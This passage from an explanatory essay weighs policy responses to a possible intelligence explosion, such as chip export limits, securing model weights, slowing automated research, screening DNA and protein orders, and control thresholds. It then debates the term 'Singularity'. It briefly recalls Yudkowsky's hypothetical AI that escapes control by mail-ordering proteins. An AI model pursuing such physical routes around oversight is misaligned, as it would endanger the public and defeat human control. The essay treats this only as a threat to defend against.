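Limits on chips are the main tool that governments have tried. AI Central reports that Amodei called American export restrictions "the thing that is holding them back", meaning Chinese developers, while Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has long argued that China will make its own chips. The value of the policy depends heavily on how much computing power a mind needs. If export limits held a country to the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips, it could run 200 minds that each need 10^18 FLOP/s, or two million that each need 10^14.

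Even in the second case, the limits would make it harder for the country to train such a mind, but a thief could copy the finished program in a few hours. Governments that expect minds to be cheap should therefore put more effort into guarding trained models and less into counting chips. They should do this early, because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

Altman recommends that developers solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country holds too much of it. That order is sensible, but if superintelligence turns out to need little computing power, leaks and theft could spread it before anyone has solved alignment. His plan works best if superintelligence needs a lot of computing power at first and less later.

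A software explosion calls for a way to slow the research itself. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare such mechanisms, without necessarily using them, in case automated research speeds up faster than institutions can follow. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wanted every laboratory to devote the vast majority of its computing to customers instead of self-improvement. Such a rule would slow research a lot if experiments are what limits it, but much less if better judgement can replace them. Inspectors would also have to distinguish customer use from self-improvement on the same chips.

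If the physical route is fast, laboratories are the place to act. Yudkowsky's imagined AI began by ordering proteins by mail, so companies that make proteins and DNA to order could check their customers and what they buy. These checks are more urgent if, as Clark says, AI can now run laboratory equipment remotely, because some of the people who might have noticed something odd are no longer there. If molecular manufacturing takes decades, the checks will do little against it, but they would still help against biological weapons, which need no new physics.

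Watching for an inflection point gives no warning, but people can decide in advance what would make them change course. The Week quotes the executive Robert Szczerba, who advises companies to know what their AI systems can do without supervision and what evidence would show that autonomy is growing faster than control. Governments could write down similar thresholds for chip stocks, research speed and progress in mechanosynthesis before the question becomes urgent. This would also at least partly address Bostrom's worry that the horizon could be crossed unnoticed.

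If a government prepares for an explosion and progress is slow for a decade, it will have wasted money and perhaps delayed some useful products. That is a smaller mistake than assuming the peak has passed, because the important decisions may then be made without the government. But strict controls concentrate power in whoever runs them, so it makes sense to begin with measures worth having anyway, such as better security for trained models.

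### Dropping the word or defining it

Many people would rather stop using the word "Singularity". Marcus complains that the executives never say what they mean by it, and doubts that later generations will look back on any single moment as "the Singularity". Foresight Institute's essay objects that the term implies infinity, which physics does not allow, and that positive feedback produces only exponentials. The physical objection is sound, but the claim about feedback is wrong, as Solomonoff's equation shows.

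The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar argument about "AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. Three people in one conversation can use it to mean a current model with a few tools, an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a conscious artificial copy of the human brain. Toner thinks such an ambiguous word makes it harder for people to plan together, though she allows that vagueness does not always matter. The word "Singularity" could cause just as much confusion.

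Restating each claim without the word "Singularity" makes it easier to check, which supports the critics. Stripe's claim becomes "since January, more people have started businesses with our service", which is true and unremarkable. Musk's November claim becomes "a machine now far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work", which LeCun and others can dispute point by point. Clark's becomes "AI has begun to raise the speed of science". Hassabis's definition leaves almost nothing to restate.

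AISafety.info explains that the alternatives to "Singularity", such as "intelligence explosion", "takeoff" and "FOOM", also have overlapping and sometimes changing meanings. Christiano's "slow takeoff", for instance, leads to hyperbolic growth, which many readers would not guess from the name. Specialists who give up "Singularity" also will not stop company heads from using it in front of investors and finance ministers.

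Others want to keep the word and settle on one meaning. In *What the Singularity Actually Means*, Miessler argues for Vinge's sense, in which models of the future stop working once something smarter than people is shaping events. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, lists the rival meanings in its glossary and says its community mainly uses the word to mean an intelligence explosion. Either approach lets readers know what a writer is claiming.

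Using the word "Singularity" also adds a claim that the plain restatements lack. Clark argued that the advances in mathematics, biology and robotics all come from the same underlying technology, and so belong to one change that will keep spreading. That claim is substantial and could be false. Because he had said that by the Singularity he meant a faster pace for science as a whole, the economists in his audience could look for it in their own figures.
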